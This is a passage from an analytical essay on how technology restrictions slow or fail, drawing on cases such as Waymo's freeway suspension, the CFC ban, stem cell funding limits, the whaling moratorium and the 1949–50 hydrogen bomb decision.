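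Waymo kept growing after Cruise stopped. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week less than two years later. In December 2026, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* put the latest count at more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 markets and reported that Motional, Tesla and Zoox were also expanding. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas. The accidents set back the companies involved far more than the field as a whole, because rivals could still serve the customers those companies left behind.

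Despite strong demand, Waymo suspended all its driverless taxi rides on freeways after California barred them on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another had tried to get around police cars that were controlling traffic. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), the ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

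Waymo also halted freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It had done much the same after similar incidents in May, and began to bring the rides back in late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its taxis kept running on ordinary streets, and in December it opened the service to teenagers in more cities. Freeway trips are only part of its business, and fighting over them could endanger its permits for the rest. A firm with a lot to lose may obey a narrow restriction promptly and focus on meeting the condition for lifting it.

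The company is not yet making the profits that would justify this patience. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Investors had still put in $16 billion that February, and lenders added $5 billion in October. They are paying for a strong position in a market that they expect to be profitable later. For a case like this the left side of the inequality needs another term, *L*, for the value of the position a firm would lose by waiting:

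*G* × *T* + *L* > *p* × *C*

*L* can be large even when *G* is negative, as long as the firm has rivals who might get there first.

### Where estimates of value mislead

*L* is also easy to exaggerate, because it depends on forecasts by people who have invested in the technology. When Waymo (2026) announced its February funding, one of its investors described a "trillion dollar transportation market". Waymo's whole division, Other Bets, takes in about $1.5 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, or 0.15 percent of that. Also in February, Waymo's co-chief executive forecast more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). With less than a month left in the year, the latest public figure was just over half that, though the true number may be higher because the company doesn't publish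 one every week.

Even if the technology succeeds, some of its benefit will go to people who pay Waymo nothing, such as pedestrians who would otherwise have been hit. Waymo says its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. If that figure is roughly right, the safety gain is large, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and cars change too often for firm conclusions.

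A technology can have value before it has customers, so sales figures can understate what is lost by waiting. When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, nobody was selling driverless rides to the public, and sales figures would have shown no demand. Spending on ordinary taxis would have been a better guide. In Dallas, where Waymo opened in February 2026, nearly 150,000 people had ridden in its cars by August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). They came from a list of people who had asked to try the service, so some of the demand was visible before the first ride.

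## Substitutes and workarounds

People may still get what they wanted from a restricted technology through a substitute or a workaround, and which one they use affects how long the slowdown lasts. A substitute, such as the methods that replaced nuclear tests, does the same job in a different way and tends to keep a restriction in place by removing the pressure to lift it. A workaround, such as Japan's research whaling, lets people continue the restricted activity, or something close to it, so the slowdown can fade while the rule stays in force.

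Users who would go back to the restricted product or activity if the rule ended tomorrow have a workaround, not a substitute. Someone whose new refrigerator works well doesn't want the old coolant back. A scientist who moves an experiment to a privately funded laboratory still wants to do what the government won't pay for. If AI developers responded to a limit on computing power by using more efficient training methods, that would also be a workaround. Smuggling and lobbying for repeal are signs that people still want the original. A fall in one country's official figures is a poor guide, because the activity may have moved elsewhere.

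A substitute also changes what producers stand to gain. A firm that could earn *S* a year by selling one gives that up if it ignores the restriction, so the simplest form of the earlier inequality becomes

(*G* − *S*) × *T* > *p* × *C*

If *S* is larger than *G*, the left side is negative and the firm would rather keep the restriction. The firm may be unable to earn *S* without a restriction, because customers won't pay more for the substitute while the original is still on sale.

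### How CFC producers came to support a ban

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many American consumer brands dropped CFC aerosols before the US banned most of them in 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the loss of the aerosol market left American producers with too many factories and kept real prices flat for more than a decade.

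By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and the company later stopped funding the work. In a position statement, DuPont (1986) said that neither the market nor regulators had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes. With those incentives, the company thought it could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years.

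The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made stricter American rules likely, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that its reasons were largely commercial. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, at better margins and with fewer competitors. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs.

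DuPont had already turned towards substitutes two years before it announced, in March 1988, that it would stop making CFCs. The announcement came less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont says it was following the science. An executive told Congress, perhaps truthfully, that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, in September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production and use by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* gives the American figures in tons weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.

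| Year | US production, weighted tons |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 311,021 |
| 1989 | 320,436 |
| 1990 | 199,697 |
| 1993 | 127,712 |
| 1995 | 34,728 |
| 1996 | 676 |

Production was still slightly higher in 1989 than before the treaty, then fell by 38 percent in a year. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the treaty eventually ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, so production didn't just move abroad.

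A common explanation for this success is that substitutes were ready before the negotiations. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested that claim by counting the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned fourteen candidate substitutes and comparing these counts with those for molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500 percent. A second statistical method gave increases of 135 and 180 percent.

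Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that firms had not been hiding finished inventions, which they would have rushed to patent. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but firms still had to test their safety and adapt them to many uses. The treaty gave firms a reason to do that work, which made the later, stricter targets cheaper to meet. When a restriction begins, whether firms believe they can make and sell a substitute therefore matters more than whether a finished one exists.

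The producers did not get everything they wanted. Electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs. A firm that supports a restriction in order to sell a substitute can also see the substitute restricted. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of future demand.

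In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States for older cars, whose air conditioners had been built to run on them. This workaround was temporary because demand shrank as the old cars wore out.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

American stem cell researchers had no good substitute when President Bush limited federal funding in August 2001. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. Bush's policy allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but not for making or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them less useful for treating patients.

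Bush's policy did not restrict private or state funding. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate in *Growing Stem Cells* that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement. Californian voters approved a $3 billion state programme in November 2004, but no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, compared with the roughly $24 million the federal government had spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, made the case that the policy had increased total funding for the field.

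Other American researchers worked with colleagues abroad. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, Americans collaborated with researchers in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. In comparable fields the ratio was 1.5.

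These workarounds were expensive. A scientist with both federal and private grants needed a separate laboratory, with its own equipment and staff, for the newer cell lines. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources it took.

Researchers disagree about whether American research suffered overall. Furman and colleagues followed the papers that cited early work on embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues counted papers on the cells themselves, as did Moon and Cho (2014) in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*. All three studies used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison because it took off at about the same time without funding limits.

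| Study | Papers counted | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing early embryonic stem cell research, up to 2007 | 59% below the expected level in 2002–03, 29% below in 2004–07 |
| Moon and Cho | 993 papers, 1998–2008 | Share of all papers rose from 22% to 31%; share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25% to 14% in 2002–05 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, 1999–2010 | 34% of papers, the same share as in RNA interference |

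Furman and colleagues also estimate a shortfall of about 51 percent in 2001. Their estimates add up to 0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.85, or nearly three years of normal output lost over seven years. But Vakili and colleagues' result suggests a total loss close to zero.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, since Vakili and colleagues also found a lag in the early 2000s, and Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a shortfall by 2007. Averaging over a decade hides a dip of a few years, particularly when most of the papers come from the end of the decade. But counting citations misses new work that doesn't build on the early papers. The policy most likely caused a real slowdown, which faded as researchers found other money and partners. Furman and colleagues note that the recovery began before much state money had arrived, so private donors and foreign partners probably mattered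 more at first.

The fall in research on new cell lines is consistent with this explanation, because the policy targeted that work. But judging from the percentages, the American share went from about two papers out of eight to five out of thirty-six, which is very little evidence.

The workarounds were also easier for some researchers than for others. Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors within two years.

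A ban on research is much harder to work around than a limit on one source of money. Vakili and colleagues list ten countries, including Germany and Italy, where laws or cultural norms constrained human embryonic stem cell research itself. Those countries produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells.

In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto created a possible substitute for embryonic stem cells by reprogramming adult mouse cells to behave much like them. His group and an American one did the same with human cells in 2007. Nobody had to destroy an embryo to make these induced pluripotent stem cells, so Bush's limits didn't apply to them.

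Induced pluripotent stem cells were not a complete substitute for embryonic ones. Many scientists still wanted President Obama to lift the limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, partly because they needed embryonic cells as a standard against which to judge the new ones, and he did so in March 2009. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) still found a high American contribution to embryonic stem cell research. Congress's separate ban on funding the destruction of embryos remained. The new cells may have helped it last by giving researchers less reason to fight it, though that is hard to test.

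### Gene therapy and the wait for safer viruses

A restricted technology can also return in a safer version, as European plant breeders hope gene-edited crops will. Gene therapy returned this way. It treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave a vector to Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old with a liver disorder. It set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and investors lost interest in the field.

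A few months later, doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to baby boys born without them. Some of the boys then developed leukaemia because the vector had inserted itself next to a gene that can cause cancer and switched it on. By 2008, five of the twenty boys treated in Paris and London had developed the disease. The FDA suspended 27 trials that used similar methods in January 2003, although it later let some resume.

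Researchers needed better vectors to solve these problems. Many turned to adeno-associated virus, which usually causes a milder immune reaction and rarely inserts itself into a patient's chromosomes. For treatments that have to insert a gene permanently, researchers redesigned the vectors to be less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack leukaemia, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma, which treats a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants.

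The restrictions don't explain all of the eighteen years between Gelsinger's death and the first American approvals. The Paris doctors were outside the FDA's reach, and they ran into a second danger that nobody had solved. Without the American halts, more patients might have received the same faulty vectors.

The career of James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania institute, is another example. A legal settlement kept him from leading human trials until 2010, but his laboratory could continue its other research, including the work that the field most needed. In the early 2000s it discovered new types of adeno-associated virus, including the one that Zolgensma uses.

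The loss of money and confidence probably delayed gene therapy somewhat. Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, five years before the United States approved one, so an earlier return may have been possible. But Glybera treated an extremely rare disease, hardly anyone bought it, and its maker let the approval lapse in 2017. Most of the delay was probably time the science needed anyway, though better funding might have shortened it.

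The newer vectors are safer, but they can still cause cancer. In clinical trials, 67 boys received Skysona, a gene therapy for a rare brain disease. By 2024, seven of them had developed blood cancers. In 2025 the FDA restricted the treatment to boys without a suitable stem cell donor and left other gene therapies on the market.

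## How many countries and firms have to comply

If a restricted technology has no good substitute, it stays out of use only while everyone able to go ahead chooses not to. The more of them there are, the less likely that becomes. Suppose each of *n* countries or firms complies with probability *q*, and each decides without regard to the others. The probability that all of them comply is

*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*ⁿ

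If each actor independently has a 0.95 probability of complying, the probability that all of them comply is 0.77 for five actors and 0.08 for fifty. To reach 0.77 with fifty actors, each would need a 0.995 probability of complying.

Full compliance becomes less likely the longer it has to last. If each actor's 0.95 chance of complying covers only a single year, the first defection in a group of five comes in the fourth or fifth year on average. In a group of fifty, the chance that at least one actor defects in the first year is 92 percent.

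Countries and firms watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. In the earlier inequality, one firm's defection raises *L*, the value of the position the others lose by waiting. It may also lower *p*, their chance of being punished, if the authorities can't pursue everyone at once. A restriction five firms have kept for years could therefore collapse within weeks of the first defection.

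Seeing rivals comply can also encourage a firm to comply, because it has less reason to fear that they will get ahead. In the extreme case, fifty firms all make the same choice, perhaps because they depend on the same supplier, and the probability that all of them comply is 0.95 instead of 0.08. Similar visibility may have helped the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which every researcher kept. Scientists publish their experiments and depend on their colleagues' good opinion, so a defector would have had trouble benefiting in secret. The pause was also short, which may have made it easier to keep.

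The calculation matters most when a single holdout can defeat the restriction, as when anyone can copy a discovery once someone has made it. In other cases, each holdout causes only the damage that comes from its own activity.

### What sets the number

The number of countries and firms that can develop a technology depends on what it costs to start, whether the work needs specialised equipment, how much of the skill is learned by practice and hard to write down, and how easily others can copy a result. Uranium enrichment is difficult on nearly all of these counts. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. This isotope is almost chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so a plant has to separate it by a tiny difference in weight, usually by passing a gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges.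 Few companies can make the parts, and governments watch who buys them. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which still needed years to produce uranium for a bomb.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on, is much easier to attempt. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that he and a small team had edited. The team used CRISPR, which makes precise changes to DNA far easier but can also cause dangerous random mutations (Michigan Public, 2025). The other steps, fertilising eggs and transferring embryos to the womb, are routine at fertility clinics. The Chinese government charged He with "illegal medical practices" and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human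 Embryos*.

In 2025 three American start-ups said they were pursuing technology to produce gene-edited babies. Lucas Harrington, who co-founded one of them, Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Cybertechmag (2025). That figure excludes the much harder job of showing that the method is safe. The article adds that none of the three companies had significant staff or facilities.

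Two of the three soon closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap Bio, which was interested in raising intelligence as well as preventing disease, closed in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months, but its co-founder Cathy Tie said she was starting another company to do some of the same work. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Preventive launched with $30 million and its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

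The number of people able to edit an embryo is a poor guide to how many will try. If a thousand laboratories could do it and each had a 1 percent chance of going ahead in a given year, about ten would do so each year, far more than the known cases. The risk of prison and professional disgrace, along with the lack of a proven market, probably keeps each laboratory's chance far below 1 percent. Still, three companies in a year, one of them well funded, suggest the chance is rising, and a single success could encourage others.

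The number of countries and firms able to develop a technology can grow while it is restricted. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, think that regulation could hold back AI's effect on economic growth, but that this would generally take lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered actors. They doubt that this is feasible, partly because better algorithms and hardware keep making AI cheaper to train. If falling costs raise the number of actors from five to fifty, the chance that all of them comply drops from 0.77 to 0.08, even though each one is as likely to comply as before.

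### Britain's bans on emigrating craftsmen and exported machinery

Eighteenth-century Britain tried to keep its rivals from acquiring its industrial skills and machines. In 1719 it banned craftsmen from emigrating to France or any other rival country and penalized attempts to lure them away. The government was then most worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, reliable textbooks and journals hardly existed, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman. After mid-century, foreign spies turned to the new textile machines, and Parliament also banned the export of tools and machinery.

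Parliament was responding in part to John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who worked for the French government for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he collected details of English technology, obtained samples of tools and products, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

The United States attracted such people too. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed there in 1789. He carried what he knew of the machines in his head, where customs officers searching ships for machine parts could not find it. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

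Smugglers also got machines out of Britain. They loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for the trade, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) draws on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the controls, and finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. Between those dates, a British engineer could legally move to France and build a spinning machine that might have been illegal to export from Britain.

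Britain could pass these laws without consulting anyone, but every skilled worker, merchant and ship's captain had to obey them. Many of these people stood to gain by breaking the laws, since workers could earn more abroad and merchants had buyers waiting.

Smuggling was one of several reasons for repeal. Many British industrialists had opposed the policy because it shrank their market and would encourage other countries to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Free traders also campaigned against it. Smuggling strengthened both groups' arguments, since British firms were giving up sales without keeping the technology at home.

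The bans may still have slowed the spread of British methods, and their failure doesn't prove that every export control will fail. According to the blog post, they failed because Britain's customs and security agencies were weak, whereas today even many foreign firms go out of their way to comply with American export rules for fear of penalties. A government with that much reach can make the expected punishment large for people outside its borders, which Georgian Britain could not do.

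### The whaling moratorium

Some countries have openly refused to comply with the moratorium on commercial whaling throughout its forty years, but catches are still a small fraction of what they were. At the peak in the 1960s, whalers killed 80,000 whales a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s*. Most of the fall from that peak came before the moratorium began. For 1983, the Committee for Whaling Statistics (1984) recorded catches of 1,683 large whales, plus 6,447 of the smaller minke whales that Japanese and Soviet fleets took in the Antarctic. Norway killed about 2,000 minkes a year on average before the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. These catches add up to roughly 10,000 whales a year, an eighth of the peak.

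The global moratorium on whaling restricted an industry that was already shrinking. Whales had become scarce, and cheaper substitutes for their oil and bone had made hunting them less profitable. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that some national fleets had already stopped whaling.

The table shows catches since then, excluding illegal catches and subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, which the moratorium allows. The figures up to 2022 are sums from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which assigns each Antarctic season to the year it began.

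| Year | Japan | Norway | Iceland | Soviet Union and South Korea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 379 | 116 | 3,097 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 241 | 29 | 78 | 0 | 348 |
| 1991 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 270 | 581 | 148 | 0 | 999 |
| 2026 | up to 412 | 418 | 93 | 0 | up to 923 |

Falling demand alone is unlikely to explain a drop as steep as the one from about 10,000 to 348 in five years. The United States helped by threatening to shut Japan out of valuable fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling after the 1986/87 season.

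In 1988, 1991, 2005 and 2018, Japan caught all its whales under the exception for research. With Norway back in commercial whaling, the total catch in 2005 was nearly seven times that of 1991, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. But former whaling countries such as Spain and Peru didn't resume whaling. Spain lost nothing when a Norwegian boat caught a whale, so *L* stayed close to zero for countries that had given up whaling.

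Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says a meeting in September 2018 had shown that countries with different views on whaling could not coexist within the commission. Japan's catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022, even though the moratorium no longer bound the country. By leaving, Japan lost its legal basis for hunting in the Antarctic, a research exception that only members could use. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) limits its commercial whaling to its own coastal waters and exclusive economic zone.

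Weak demand also keeps catches low. Japan's consumption of whale meat has fallen from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026), and only 1 to 2 percent of Norwegians eat it regularly. Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) reports that Norway's whalers caught 418 minkes in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641. They left about three-quarters of the quota unused, so the quota isn't what limits their catch.

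The commission's voting rule also protects the moratorium, because changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority. In September 2024, Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a proposal to overturn the moratorium, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*. Opponents of whaling need the same majority to create a sanctuary, and their proposal for one in the South Atlantic fell four votes short at the 2026 meeting, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

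Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales from 1986 to August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). That is a little over half the number killed worldwide in the peak year. Clare Perry, an adviser to the agency, told Mongabay that the moratorium "literally saved the great whales from extinction". She may be right about the species closest to extinction, but depletion and substitutes had already eliminated most of the industry. The moratorium's clearest effect was to stop most of the remaining whaling, and it may also have kept the industry from growing back as whale numbers recovered.

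### When one country can restrict a technology alone

A country can keep a restriction on its own for a long time if it loses little to its rivals. The American ban on supersonic flight over land also applies to foreign civil aircraft, so foreign airlines can't win passengers by offering faster flights over the United States. American aircraft makers might have lost out if a foreign competitor had found a large market elsewhere, but only British Airways and Air France ever bought Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner.

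Iceland may soon add another case, as its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently and has a majority in parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The country has one whaling company left. It caught 93 fin whales in 2026, when bad weather disrupted the season, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland's Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). Norway and Japan could keep whaling without gaining much from Iceland's absence, so their refusal to stop is a weak reason for Iceland to continue.

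The loss from a restriction is harder to judge when the technology is new, and companies that want the restriction lifted have an incentive to exaggerate the loss. Their warnings deserve more weight if customers or skilled workers have begun to leave, as they did in Britain. Governments may tolerate losing sales to another country but not losing a military advantage.

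## State-run programmes and national security

When a government is a technology's only customer, it can end the technology with one decision, because no other buyer will keep it going. But governments can override restrictions just as quickly when they fear a rival. State control is therefore a poor predictor of how long a slowdown will last unless we know why the government wants the technology.

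In the earlier inequality, *L* was the value of the position a firm would lose by waiting. For a government with a rival, it is roughly

*L* = *r* × *D*

where *r* is the probability that the rival goes ahead and *D* is the damage from being without the technology if it does. Nobody can easily punish a great power, so *p* × *C* is usually small and most of the argument is about *r* and *D*. Officials have to guess at both, often from poor intelligence.

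### Two aircraft with a single backer

In 1946 the United States began work on a military aircraft that would run on a nuclear reactor and could in principle stay in the air for days. By GAO's figures, the programme had cost $1,040 million when it ended in March 1961. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and reactors, paid almost all of it in nearly equal shares. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype of the aircraft.

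In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) wrote that the chance of a militarily useful nuclear-powered aircraft was "still very remote" after nearly fifteen years of work. He expected a first experimental flight to cost at least another $1 billion. He also asked for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for twice the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. A bomber that could stay airborne would have been hard to destroy in a surprise attack, but so were missiles hidden at sea or in hardened silos. Manufacturers protested loudly, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*, but they had no other buyer for a nuclear-powered bomber.

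The US nuclear aircraft programme had survived earlier cuts. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson abruptly cancelled its test flights in 1953, according to an Air Force Materiel Command history. A planned weapon system was cancelled in 1956, and GAO found that the programme's goal kept shifting between research and a usable weapon. Fear of the Soviet Union helped keep the work going. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week wrongly reported that the Soviets were flying a nuclear-powered bomber. Once the United States had enough missiles, a Soviet nuclear bomber would have mattered much less, and no air force has needed one since.

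Maas counts nuclear-powered aircraft among his examples of restraint. Kennedy's stated reasons for cancelling the programme were cost and poor prospects, although the heavy shielding needed to protect the crew was partly why the aircraft was so hard to build. The case is stronger evidence that substitutes keep a technology out of use than that governments give up dangerous technologies.

The American supersonic airliner also depended on public money. Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, just after the airline Pan American reserved several Concordes. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost and chose Boeing to build it, and 26 airlines reserved 122 of the aircraft. Critics in Congress objected to the cost, the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Many economists also thought a commercially sound airliner wouldn't need a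 subsidy. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. The government had spent roughly $1 billion, including the cost of closing the project, without flying a prototype.

Two months later the House of Representatives voted to revive the airliner. Boeing warned that restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused. The airlines had reserved places in a queue without committing to pay for development, and Boeing would not pay for it alone. Fuel then became much more expensive, the FAA closed overland routes to supersonic airliners, and Concorde's poor sales discouraged anyone from trying again. NASA and Boeing studied a new supersonic airliner in the 1990s, but NASA ended the programme in 1999 after Boeing lost interest.

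Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner were already flying when Congress voted in 1971 to end funding for an American one. Congress knowingly let foreign rivals take the lead because the country stood to lose exports and prestige but not its safety.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than many American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

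The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build it, because a weapon able to destroy hundreds of square miles could only be for killing vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building one too, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms used above, they thought *D* was small.

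The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country preparing or carrying out a test.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to the commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), they agreed that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans, who would need at least three years. They also agreed that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test, and that having the bomb might not add much to its power to retaliate by 1956. Henry Smyth, who voted against, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision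 to go ahead at full speed.

Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, objected that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake the confidence of America's allies. The other, Strauss (1949), doubted in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the Kremlin would believe a promise not to build it. Both were willing to try secret talks with Moscow first. All five accepted that if the Soviets tested first, the United States would learn of it at once but might need three years or more to catch up, which gave the dissenters' argument some force.

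President Truman asked three officials to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press, he had made up his mind by the time they met on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. His advisers had wanted to restrict the weapons programme, but he set a condition for ending it instead.

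The condition was unlikely to be met. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States had proposed that an international agency own and run all dangerous nuclear facilities. Gordon Arneson, who worked on the negotiations, told the Truman Library that the Soviets would not agree to anything that opened their territory. He recalled Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that inspection would have shown how weak the country was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a different explanation, which may be compatible with Arneson's, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

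Officials also worried that finding out whether the bomb would work might settle whether to build it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes a warning to that effect from the document behind Truman's directive. A later Pentagon memo in the U.S. State Department's records urged faster work because it would be "disastrous" if the Soviets built the bomb first.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could have waited safely. He thought the Soviet test of 1953 would have given enough warning, and better computers would have sped up the American work that followed. Even in his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have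 tested a full hydrogen bomb no earlier than 1955. He thought 1957 or 1958 more likely, by which time the United States would already have tested its own.

York had the benefit of hindsight. Truman couldn't know how far the Soviets had got, and they had just built an atomic bomb sooner than expected. His advisers were also asking him to create a new restriction, and refusing a new restriction is easier than breaking an existing one. Still, the case shows that a government may go ahead with a new weapon even when its own experts think it already has enough weapons and could detect a rival's test.

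### The test moratorium of 1958–61

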